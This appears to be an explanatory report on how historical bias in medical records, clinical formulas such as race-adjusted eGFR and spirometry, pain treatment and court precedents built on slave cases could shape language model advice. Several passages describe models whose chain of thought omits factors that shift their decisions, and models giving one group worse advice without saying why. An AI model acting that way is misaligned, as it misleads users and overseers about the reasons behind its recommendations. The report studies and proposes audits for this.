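# Historical bias from medical and legal text in language model recommendations

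## Historical bias, and how a language model could inherit it

Historical bias is an unjustified difference in how people treated or described groups in the past, preserved in records that may be accurate. If a hospital gave women weaker painkillers than men for the same injury, the doctors' notes would contain historical bias even if they correctly recorded every prescription. Medical journals and court opinions hold many decades of such records. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge collections of text that include these journals and opinions.

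People now ask these models medical and legal questions, such as which treatment to choose, how long a sentence should be, who should get custody of the children after a divorce, and whether a landlord can keep a deposit. The concern is that past unequal treatment could shape the answers, and that a biased answer would look like any other. It is not obvious that this happens, because developers work to make their models fair, and the models also learn from the many medical and legal texts that criticize past practice.

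### How a model learns to write

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). Its developers gather training text, such as books, papers, web pages and court opinions. A training program takes a passage, hides what comes next, and has the model assign a probability to every word that could follow. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the actual next word would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of words.

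The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is small if the model gave that word a probability of 90% and large if it gave 1%. On average, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies in the text. If seven in ten notes that begin a certain way continue with "morphine", the best possible prediction gives "morphine" a probability of 70%, whether or not the doctors were right to give it.

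After this stage, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to avoid harmful or biased statements. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then have it write answers, which people or other models score, and adjust the parameters towards answers that score well. A crude generalisation about an ethnic group scores badly, so the model stops producing it. But post-training starts from the parameters learned in the first stage. It might remove a pattern or only teach the model not to express it, and a polite answer does not show which has happened.

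Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they respond, which often improves the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) treats the chain of thought as one more output that people can monitor, and advises against reading it as an account of how the model reached its answer. The paper points out that this reasoning may not contain everything that influenced the result, even when the model needs it to solve the task. It looks for unverbalized biases, factors that systematically change a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as reasons.

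### Who asks models for advice

People already routinely ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, and that seven in ten of the US health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, found that 29% of adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

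Most of these people also see doctors, but 14% of recent users told Gallup that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Gallup projects that this represents about 14 million US adults.

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Much of that use is for paperwork, but 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026), which covers the same survey. When they do, they receive the medical literature through a model.

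The figures for legal advice are smaller. The British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the last two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 of them (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it, on matters from faulty goods to evictions and dismissal. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, so those given bad advice would usually have had another source to compare it with, such as relatives, search engines or an advice line. But chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

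Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of lawyers at US firms use AI at least weekly, with legal research among the leading uses. Judges are more cautious. More than 60% of the federal judges who answered a Northwestern survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work, according to the university's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 112 of 502 judges replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. Research was the most common use, and fewer than 5% used AI to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. The risk that a model will recommend harsher sentences for one group is therefore, for now, mostly a future one in American federal courts, but models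 that give one group worse advice about symptoms or custody could be affecting people today.

### What historical bias is, and what it is not

The standard definition of historical bias comes from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019, revised 2021). They object to the common complaint that "data is biased" because it lumps together problems with different causes and remedies, and they sort the causes by the stage at which each one enters, from data collection to deployment. Historical bias enters first, and it arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", when the world as it is or was leads a model to harmful outcomes. In the 2019 version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, they call it a "normative concern with the state of the world" and give the example of an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5%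 of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so a search engine that showed 5% women would have been accurate, but people could still reasonably object to it.

The idea is older than machine learning's current form. Friedman and Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems*, wrote of "preexisting bias", which has its roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes and which a computer system then takes over. A more statistical version appears in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025): historical bias is present when some variable that matters for the task depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as race or sex, and in principle should not. For a medical treatment one can write this as

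P(treatment | need, group A) ≠ P(treatment | need, group B),

where the two groups have the same need and nothing else justifies the gap. Statistics can establish the inequality. The last clause takes a judgment about medicine, law or ethics, and no quantity of data supplies it.

Several other problems look similar from outside. A plain factual error is the simplest to separate. If a note gives the wrong dose, someone can check it against the pharmacy's records and correct it. Historical bias survives that check, because the patient really did receive the weaker drug. (A false belief may well have caused the doctor's choice, for instance that some group feels less pain. The mistake then lies in the doctor's reason, and the entry in the notes is still true.)

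Outdated knowledge is also different from historical bias. Doctors used to prescribe bed rest for ordinary back pain and now mostly tell patients to keep moving. The old advice was wrong for everybody, so it created no gap between groups, and newer text corrects it. Historical bias was unjustified even by the standards people claimed to apply at the time, and newer text helps only if practice has since improved. An old textbook may contain both.

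Another source of bias is an unrepresentative sample, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. They use an example of two colleagues to show how it differs from historical bias. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker trains a model to rate job candidates, using ratings that people gave earlier applicants, and finds that it marks women down. He also adds many more women to the data, but his model doesn't improve because the new ratings come from the same kind of rater. More data fixes a shortage of examples, but when an unfair pattern runs through all the examples, adding more only reinforces it.

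The hiring case also involves what Suresh and Guttag call measurement bias, because the builder wanted to know who was qualified but used good ratings as a proxy. Their medical example is the use of "pain medication prescribed by doctor" as a proxy for the patient's pain. They note that these categories overlap. Unequal prescribing is historical bias in the record, and it also becomes a measurement problem when someone treats the prescription as evidence of how much pain the patient had.

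Finally, some differences between groups are real and relevant. Suresh and Guttag note that requiring identical predictions for all groups might make sense in hiring but would be wrong in medicine, where sex and race can play an important role in understanding a patient's symptoms. An adviser that ignored every such difference would treat some patients badly.

Researchers use the word "bias" in two senses, one descriptive and one that implies unfairness. Arcuschin and colleagues use it descriptively, for any systematic change in a model's decisions that follows from adding or removing some attribute, and say explicitly that they do not mean unfairness. One model in their hiring tests, QwQ-32B, accepted candidates about four percentage points more often when the application showed more ability in Spanish. That preference makes sense for a job on a bilingual helpline but is hard to defend for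 a job that involves no Spanish. The measurement is the same in both cases, so a statistically significant result does not distinguish them. Much of the confusion about biased models comes from treating evidence of bias in the descriptive sense as proof of unfairness.

### A hospital with two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B for the same fracture. The two sets of patients match in injury severity, age, other illnesses and what they want. Doctors give strong pain relief to 700 patients in group A and 500 in group B, and they record every decision correctly.

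A model trained on these notes does best by predicting strong relief with 70% probability for a patient in group A and 50% for one in group B. Under the logarithmic penalty described above (using natural logarithms), its average penalty is about 0.652 per patient, compared with about 0.673 for an even-handed model that predicts 60% for everyone. Training therefore pushes the model towards the difference between the groups, because the difference helps to predict what the doctors wrote. Another million notes from the same hospital would only make the model's estimates of the same two probabilities more precise.

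The 70% and 50% figures are perfect forecasts of what the hospital does, but at least one is wrong as a guide to what patients need, since the two groups are assumed to need the same thing. Nobody can tell from the notes which one. If 70% was the right share, at least 200 people in group B went without relief they needed. If 50% was right, at least 200 people in group A took strong drugs they would have been better off without. The natural correction, treating group B like group A, might therefore be wrong.

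A model's recommendation to a patient depends on how the model turns probabilities into an answer. If it picks each option with the probability it assigns to it, the advice reproduces the 20-point gap. If it always gives the likelier option, everyone in group A is recommended strong relief, but group B has no likelier option because its rate is exactly 50%. If the hospital had treated 55% of group B, both groups would get the same advice and the gap would disappear. If it had treated 45%, nobody in group B would be recommended strong relief, and a 25-point gap in the record would become a 100-point gap in the advice. The bias in a model's recommendations therefore need not be the same size as the bias in its training text.

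*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes a similar problem in an older kind of software. A care-management algorithm systematically underestimated the health needs of Black patients because it based its predictions on cost, and structural inequities had shaped the costs.

Unlike the imaginary hospital's model and that algorithm, a chatbot is trained on much more than one hospital's notes. Its training text includes clinical guidelines, ethics textbooks, and studies that document and condemn unequal treatment. A user who asks what a patient *should* receive is also not asking it to complete a note, so the prompt may well steer it towards the guidelines. The hospital example therefore shows how a model could predict the record correctly but misjudge what patients need, and experiments are needed to measure how often real models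 do this.

### Would the reason survive being stated?

The example was easy because we assumed equal need. We can't assume that in real cases, so we need a way to tell acceptable differences in advice from unacceptable ones. A workable test is whether the difference would be justified if the reason for it were stated openly.

Two patients have severe acne and are alike except that one is pregnant. A model suggests isotretinoin to the patient who isn't pregnant and warns the other against it. This difference is justified because any doctor would give the reason, "this drug can cause severe birth defects", and any patient would want to hear it. With the two fracture patients, the model suggests strong pain relief to one and a mild painkiller to the other. This difference is not justified, because the only reason available is "doctors used to give people of your race less", and no one would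 give a patient that as a ground for treatment.

A reason that can be stated openly also has to be true and relevant. Some openly stated reasons in medicine turned out to be unsound, including some of those behind race adjustment, a term in a medical formula that changes a patient's result according to race. People will also disagree about some reasons even when all the facts are known. Stating a reason openly does not settle those disagreements, but it does allow others to dispute the reason.

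Custody is a harder case. Czech law on the care of children after divorce is neutral between mothers and fathers, but *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) cites Ministry of Justice figures in which mothers received sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, while awards to both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. Some of that imbalance may reflect who had been looking after the children, which is a legitimate consideration, and some may reflect assumptions about mothers and fathers, but the totals do not separate the two. If a father asks a chatbot what share of the children's time he should seek, it can give him a true and useful forecast by saying that courts there have mostly favoured mothers, though less than they used to. But if it recommends a smaller share than it would to a mother with identical facts, and doesn't tell him, he cannot weigh the reason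 because he doesn't know there was one. Forecasts and recommendations are especially hard to distinguish in law because courts rely on their own earlier decisions as precedent, so past practice can be part of the correct answer.

A researcher can apply the test to a model without knowing the actual reason for its advice. The researcher writes two cases that are identical in every relevant fact and differ only in the patient's race or the parent's sex. If the advice consistently differs between them, no legitimate reason can explain the difference, which leaves only group membership.

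### The argument in five steps

The claim that medical and legal history biases the advice of language models depends on five smaller claims, all of which must be true. Someone who is 80% confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% confident in all five together. The five claims must also hold for the same pattern of bias. Unequal pain treatment in old journals and custody advice that favours mothers would each support only part of a separate argument. Here are the five claims, each with what would refute it.

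1. The texts record unjustified differences. This would be false if the differences went away once researchers compared patients with equal need, or parties with equal facts. It would be weakened if the texts that models learn from mostly described unequal treatment in order to criticise it, since a model might then learn the criticism.

2. Training passes the differences on. To refute this, one could test a model before any post-training and find that its predictions do not vary with the group. Another refutation would be to change the relevant training text and find that the model's behaviour stays put, because in that case the behaviour has some other source.

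3. The differences survive post-training. They do not if a gap that is present before post-training is gone afterwards, including when a name or a neighbourhood hints at the group and no one mentions it outright. Post-training could also overshoot. In the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, the gender and race effects that models left out of their reasoning all favoured women and Black candidates, by roughly three to five percentage points. Those are systematic shifts, but they run against the traditional direction of discrimination in hiring, and it would be odd to call them simple inheritance.

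4. They change recommendations. A model can associate a group with a stereotype and still give everyone the same advice. The way to find out is a matched-case audit, which changes one attribute of a case and compares the answers. This step fails if the answers differ no more than the noise floor, meaning how often the model changes its answer when someone simply runs the same prompt again. One well-made audit with no difference would not refute it for all models and all questions. A run of them, large enough to detect a difference that would matter to patients or litigants, would come close.

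5. The answer does not say so. Here the refutation would be models that regularly name the attribute as a reason when it has in fact changed their advice. That would leave the unfairness in place, but readers could see it and object. If the attribute goes unmentioned, a patient who reads a single answer has nothing to object to: the recommendation is fluent, the stated reasons are medical, and the other patient's answer is on somebody else's screen.

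## What past medical practice left in the medical literature

Readers usually have to infer unequal treatment from patterns across many records. Race adjustment is easier to see because it appears as a number in clinical formulas. The best-documented examples are the formulas for kidney and lung function.

### The kidney formula

The glomerular filtration rate, the rate at which the kidneys filter waste from the blood, is the best overall measure of how well they work. Measuring it directly takes an infusion and carefully timed blood and urine samples, so doctors estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys slow down. This estimate, called eGFR, is less reliable because creatinine also depends on muscle mass, diet and some drugs, so two people with equally good kidneys can have different levels.

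*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes how the race term arose in 1999 from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial of diet in kidney patients. The investigators fitted an equation to 1,070 patients and tested it on another 558. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black patients had higher measured kidney function, so the equation raised their estimated kidney function, by 21% in its later form. Study staff had assigned race by skin colour, and the analysis counted 87 Hispanic and 17 Asian patients as white. To explain the finding, the investigators wrote that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". The studies they cited used convenience samples and lacked validated ways of measuring muscle.

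Most US laboratories came to report eGFR whenever a doctor ordered a creatinine test, so the adjustment reached doctors as part of a lab result. In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published a more accurate equation with a smaller race term. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, it reads

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

A 45-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.8 had an eGFR of 18.0 if he was white and 20.9 (18.0 × 1.159) if he was Black. American patients can start to collect waiting time for a donor kidney when they begin dialysis or when their eGFR falls to 20, so the white man qualified and the Black man with the same blood test did not. The Black man had to wait until his unadjusted eGFR fell to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159). If he was losing three points a year, he qualified about eleven months later than a white man whose eGFR fell at the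 same rate.

In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended dropping race from the eGFR calculation. The network that runs the US transplant system barred race-based formulas for listing from 27 July 2022, and in January 2023 it began requiring hospitals to restore lost waiting time. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, examined the results at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. Of 274 Black patients flagged for review, 109 had time restored, with a mean of 2.7 years, a median of 1.7 and a maximum of 21. Another 104 had none restored because the hospital could not find old lab results showing that they qualified. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney, but without a comparison group it is hard to say how many did so because of the correction.

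The 2021 equation drops the race term and is also a new fit to the data. It gives the 45-year-old about 19.1 whatever his race, which is higher than the white man's old result and lower than the Black man's. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the European laboratory federation still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients. This man would therefore get about 19.1 in Chicago and 18.0 in a European laboratory that follows the federation.

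### The lung formula

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces the much older lung adjustment to the mid-19th century, when the London doctor John Hutchinson invented the spirometer, a device that measures how much air a person can breathe out. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician in the United States, used one to compare enslaved Black people with free white people. He found about 20% lower lung function in the enslaved group and concluded that Black people were biologically fit for slavery. Later researchers kept finding a gap and attributing it to inborn differences.

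The software in a spirometer divides the patient's result by the result it predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and until recently the same race. Modern equations predict results 12–15% lower for Black patients than for white patients of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. Suppose the software predicts 4.0 litres for a white patient and 13% less, 3.48 litres, for a Black patient. If both breathe out 3.0 litres, the white patient is at 75% of the predicted value and the Black patient at 86%. Since doctors usually treat 80% and above as normal, only the white patient would be classed as having impaired lungs.

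The gap in the measurements is real, but its meaning is less clear because the "healthy" people from whom researchers derived the normal values may have differed in exposure to pollution or in undetected disease. An equation built on such a sample would include part of the damage in its normal values.

In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations for lung function. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* gives as one reason that low lung function is associated with similar mortality in every racial group. The new equations are a weighted average of the old race-specific ones, as *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out, so they still include the old data. The recommendation stands in 2026. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function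 Testing Interpretation*, from August, cites growing evidence that the new equations predict breathlessness, walking distance and death at least as well as the old ones. It also notes that the recommended equations for total lung capacity and gas transfer are based only on white populations.

The switch to race-neutral equations raised the number of Black people diagnosed with restricted lungs by nearly 40% among the patients examined in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*. A worse result can help or hurt a patient, depending on how it is used. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, annual disability pay was projected to rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans, although the Department of Veterans Affairs has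 questioned the estimates. Under the same projections, about 750,000 Black adults would newly fail the lung standard for firefighters. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were also less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient, which could prevent a dangerous operation but could also prevent a cure.

### Should race have been removed?

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) made an influential case against race adjustment in these two formulas and about ten others. They argue that biology doesn't justify different coefficients, because people vary genetically more within racial groups than between them. The categories are also hard to apply, since nobody has said which kidney formula to use for a patient with a white mother and a Black father.

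Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) give the best-known defence of using race in clinical prediction in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*. They accept that race may be a crude stand-in for ancestry, poverty and much else, but argue that this does not matter, because a variable need not cause an illness to help predict it. They show mathematically that a clinician who wants the best expected health for a patient does at least as well by using every variable with predictive power as by leaving some out. This is because someone with more information can always make the same choice as before, and will sometimes see a better one.

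This reasoning is valid, but adjusting for race only helps if race predicts the outcome in the population where doctors use the formula, and sometimes it doesn't. A score for kidney stones gave patients three extra points out of thirteen for not being Black, but Vyas and colleagues report that race was not predictive when other researchers tested the score on new patients. The kidney multiplier has a similar problem outside the United States. Mohottige and colleagues cite studies in which it substantially overestimated kidney function in people of African ancestry living in Europe, and others in which the equations did poorly in Ghana and South Africa. A large share of the Black participants behind the 2009 equation came from one American trial of people with high blood pressure, nearly half of whom had incomes below $15,000 a year. The equation applied the 15.9% difference found in the study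 participants to everyone identified as Black.

Removing race made the estimates somewhat worse for Americans when creatinine is the only blood marker. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, describes two main studies. One found larger errors without race. The other found that a refitted equation sorted patients into disease stages about as well as before but kept a modest bias. The 2021 equation tends to give estimates that are slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for everyone else. Both studies suggested the same solution, measuring a blood protein called cystatin C, which gives estimates that need no race term. Manski and colleagues would accept that solution, since they defend using race only until doctors have better measures of whatever it stands in for.

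The two sides also disagree about which errors matter. Critics worry that results that are too high delay specialist care and transplants for a group that already has more kidney failure. Defenders worry that results that are too low may lead doctors to withhold the diabetes drug metformin, reduce chemotherapy doses or turn down healthy kidney donors. Deleting the race term from the 2009 equation, without refitting it, would have moved about 981,000 more Black American adults into the range for chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. The change would have given some of them a useful early warning and others a false alarm.

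Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks what the number is used for. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes decisions in which everyone wants the same outcome, such as getting a donor organ, from those in which each patient wants the right choice, such as whether to take a statin. The argument from Manski and colleagues is strongest for the second kind. A drug dose should rest on the most accurate estimate available, and a patient gains nothing from an estimate that errs in a currently favored direction. On a transplant list, moving one person up moves another down, so accuracy is only part of what makes the rule fair. Vyas and colleagues argue that as long as the cause of the creatinine difference is unknown, doctors should prefer the practice that may narrow health gaps. This is a value judgment, and Manski and colleagues are right that the two camps are partly pursuing different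 goals.

The stakes may also be smaller than argued, at least in some areas. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that including race made risk estimates substantially more accurate but improved patients' expected outcomes only modestly. A better estimate changes a decision only for people near the threshold, though a kidney patient at 18 was one of them.

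The kidney case is mixed evidence about what models inherit. The literature certainly contains a rule that treated patients differently by race. The measured difference behind the rule was real in the original samples, but the explanation by muscle mass was poorly supported, and using the rule to hold back transplant listing is the hardest part to defend.

### Pain

No blood test measures pain, so treatment depends on whether the clinician believes the patient. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence on human clinicians before testing models. American studies over twenty years consistently found that minority patients received less pain treatment than white patients, across types of pain and medical settings. In emergency departments, opioid prescribing rose after quality campaigns in the late 1990s, but white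 patients remained more likely to get an opioid.

As with the imaginary hospital, the higher rate was not always the right one, given how freely American doctors prescribed opioids in those years.

To look for a cause of the racial gap in pain treatment, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked white medical students and residents whether they agreed with false statements about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Half endorsed such beliefs, and those participants rated a Black patient's pain lower and made less accurate treatment recommendations. Because the study used written cases, it shows that false beliefs and lower pain ratings go together, but not that the beliefs explain the gap in real hospitals. It does show that such beliefs persisted among medical trainees well into this century.

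Findings on sex differences in pain treatment conflict. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which women and men reported similar pain, but 60% of women received any painkiller, compared with 67% of men, and 45% received an opioid, compared with 56%. The women also waited longer. In a separate experiment with simulated back-pain patients, only female clinicians gave women higher ratings than men for antidepressants and mental-health referral. Reviews find substantial sex differences in pain itself and inconsistent results on how men and women respond to treatment, so some differences in care could be appropriate. Someone testing a model for inherited bias can predict its direction with some confidence for race, but for sex the direction depends on the setting and on what is measured.

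### Women missing from the trials

Past practice sometimes left gaps in the medical literature. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials, mainly to protect fetuses. It reversed the advice in 1993, and that year Congress required medical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women. The drugs approved in between stayed on the market with doses that companies had worked out largely in men. The usual example is the sleeping pill zolpidem, which went on sale in the early 1990s with the same recommended dose for both sexes. The FDA did not halve the dose for women until 2013, because women clear the drug more slowly and could still be impaired when driving the next morning.

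Mohottige and colleagues describe an example from kidney medicine, the Cockcroft-Gault equation of 1976. Cockcroft and Gault derived it from data on 249 hospitalised men in Canada. For women, they suggested multiplying the result by 0.85, a figure based on earlier work because their own study included no women. Doctors still use the equation when giving cancer drugs.

Suresh and Guttag's term for this is representation bias, although discrimination and excessive caution caused it. Researchers have collected much of the missing data since 1993, but a model cannot learn from trials that nobody ran. Where only the old studies exist, a model will probably give women advice based on data from men, with no sign in the text that anything is missing.

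### What doctors write about patients

Bias can also enter through wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort stigmatizing language into doubt, blame and maligning, and give pairs of sentences that report the same facts. A neutral note might say that a patient "still has 10/10 pain", while a doubting one says that the patient "is insisting" on it. A man who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" becomes, in the blaming version, one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". Another patient did his own reading and thinks he may have fibromyalgia, but the maligning version says he "decided" he has it "based on a Google search".

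The wording of a medical note affects how the next clinician treats the patient. Citing an experiment by Goddu and colleagues (2018) and later work, Huang and colleagues report that physicians who read a stigmatizing note treat the patient less aggressively than those who read a neutral one, and are more likely to disregard objective clinical facts. One doctor's irritation can therefore reduce the pain relief a colleague later offers the same patient. The effect can also differ by race even when a note doesn't mention race, because most Americans with sickle cell disease are Black, and patients with the disease are often suspected without basis of seeking drugs.

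Most hospital notes are confidential, which limits how many end up in training text. A model is more likely to encounter this language when a hospital asks it to summarise a chart or suggest a treatment, and the wording can then affect its response much as it would affect a doctor's.

### Why withdrawn doctrine stays in the text

When a laboratory changes its kidney formula, it updates its software and new reports stop using the old formula, but the papers that published the old formula stay in the literature. Journals retract articles for serious error or misconduct, and the 1999 and 2009 kidney papers contain neither. They report what the investigators measured and the equation that fitted it. Nobody rewrites them when a task force changes its advice, or recalls the textbooks, lecture notes and exam questions that relied on them.

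The literature on the kidney formula includes more than twenty years of text that treats the race term as correct, followed by about five years in which the profession rejects it. Patients' charts from those years still show the adjusted results. The medical calculator site QxMD has a page with the 2009 equation, including "1.159 [if black]". Critics also add more copies of the formula, because they have to write it out to object to it.

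A model also trained on the criticism could well give the current formula when someone asks which one to use, but researchers have found models repeating the old race-based claims. Old passages are a problem because most contain no date or warning. A 2005 textbook chapter that tells students to multiply by 1.21 was good teaching when it came out, and its wording has not changed.

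## What past law left in court opinions

A court decision keeps its authority until a court, a legislature or a constitutional amendment takes it away, whereas a clinical formula loses its authority when researchers publish a better one. In the United States, England and other common-law countries, judges decide new disputes partly by following earlier decisions, which lawyers call precedents. A ruling from a state's highest court binds the lower courts of that state, even if their judges think it was wrong. Those judges can find rulings from other states persuasive but don't have to follow them. There are good reasons to follow precedent, since people can plan around known rules, and two litigants with the same facts should get the same answer even if their cases are decades apart.

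A decision is good law if courts may still rely on it. It stops being good law when a higher court reverses it, when a later court with the power to do so overrules it, or when a statute or constitutional amendment displaces it. A decision can also lose its authority on one point and keep it on others. Age alone doesn't end a decision's authority, though judges mostly cite recent cases. Simard (2023), in *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*, notes that cases over a century old made up about 1% of the citations in Arkansas courts between 1950 and 2000. *Do Pre-1970 Precedents Still Matter?* (2025) concludes that decisions from before 1970 still significantly influence Canadian case law, especially in certain fields.

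### Slave cases

In 1837, slave catchers led by Edward Prigg seized Margaret Morgan and her children in Pennsylvania, a free state where she had lived for five years, and took them to Maryland as slaves. Pennsylvania convicted Prigg of kidnapping. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the state's law conflicted with the federal Fugitive Slave Act.

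Since the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, nobody can use *Prigg* to recover a person. But courts still cite the decision on the boundary between state and federal power. The Daily Record's *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today* counts 274 rulings since 1842 that cite *Prigg*. One is a 1989 Supreme Court decision that overturned most of an $850,000 award to a white football coach who said that a Texas school had reassigned him because of his race. In The Conversation, Simard describes a 2013 dispute over a tribe's land and a 2016 dispute over gambling on college sports in which federal appeals judges cited *Prigg* without addressing its origins.

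Most slave cases are much less famous disputes over wills, loans and sales in which the property was an enslaved person. In *Citing Slavery*, the 2020 article that drew attention to the subject, Simard found hundreds of opinions from the previous three decades that cite such cases. In 80% of those citations, the judge did not mention slavery.

Simard, a law professor at Michigan State University, also founded the Citing Slavery Project, a public database of slave cases and the later cases that cite them. By June 2024 it had collected more than 12,000 slave cases and more than 40,000 citing cases, according to *Changing the persistent legacy of slavery in the law* (Ward, 2024). In February 2025 The Daily Record gave the same number of slave cases but only "more than 7,000 direct citations", so the two citation figures must measure different things.

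The best-known figure is Simard's estimate that 18% of all published US decisions are slave cases, cite one, or cite a case that cites one. In May 2022 the figure was 13%, according to Legal History Blog's *Simard to Speak on the Precedential Weight of Slavery* (2022). Simard drew 200 slave cases at random and traced later citations through Harvard's digital collection of US case law. He found 19,798 decisions that cite a case citing one of the 200. There are about 11,000 slave cases in all, 55 times as many as in his sample, so he scaled the result up to roughly a million decisions out of 6.7 million.

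That scaling assumes that each extra slave case leads to new decisions, but many lead to the same ones. For comparison, Simard also drew 200 cases at random from the 197,183 cases of every kind decided before 1866, and these led to 27,794 decisions at two steps. Scaling this up in the same way gives about 27 million decisions for the whole group, four times as many as exist. The 18% is probably too high for the same reason, although the error should be smaller because there are far fewer slave cases.

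The comparison also shows that courts have cited slave cases about as often as other old cases. Later courts have cited the median slave case 5 times and the median case from the general sample 4.5 times. Judges have not avoided slave cases, but a citation to one doesn't show that slavery influenced the result, because, as Simard acknowledges, it may be a passing mention or even a rejection.

### What the warning flags cover

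Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated the case. The main citators are KeyCite, on the research database Westlaw, and Shepard's, on LexisNexis. According to Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags*, a red flag on Westlaw means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. In *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard's Symbols*, Dixon-Caldwell (2025) writes on a law library's blog that a case without a flag "is still good law".

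A missing warning flag is a reasonable sign that a case is still good law, but it only means that the legal research service has not marked the case. If abolition removed the basis for a decision and no court later overruled it, nothing may trigger a warning. Simard found in 2020 that neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis flagged slave cases as questionable. By June 2023 he had begun asking both companies to add a symbol for these cases, according to Michigan Public's *Slave cases are still cited as good law across the U.S*. Neither appears to have added one since.

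He had more success with *The Bluebook*, the standard American guide to legal citation. Since 2021, its Rule 10.7.1(d) has required writers to add "(enslaved party)" or "(enslaved person at issue)" when they cite such a case. But Ziff (2023), in *Citation, Slavery, and the Law as Choice*, points out that the rule is in the part of the guide meant for law journals, and that practising lawyers and judges follow a different part. A professor must therefore disclose the slavery context in a footnote, which has no legal force, but a judge can rely on the same case to decide a dispute without mentioning that context. By June 2023, four judges had used the label anyway.

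### Can a slave case state a sound rule?

In *Citing Slavery in the BlueBook*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professors Will Baude and Stephen Sachs object to the labels on slave cases. They argue that because courts treated enslaved people as ordinary property, these cases sometimes state ordinary rules of law well. Lawyers cite *Wiscart v. Dauchy* on how the Supreme Court may review lower courts, and that rule does not depend on what the parties owned. Nearly every old case rests on facts that have since changed. *McCulloch v. Maryland*, an 1819 decision about the Bank of the United States, is still good law though the bank closed long ago. Baude and Sachs accept that some slave cases are bad authority, because judges stretched the law to protect slavery or because the issue was peculiar to slavery, but they want lawyers to make that argument case by case.

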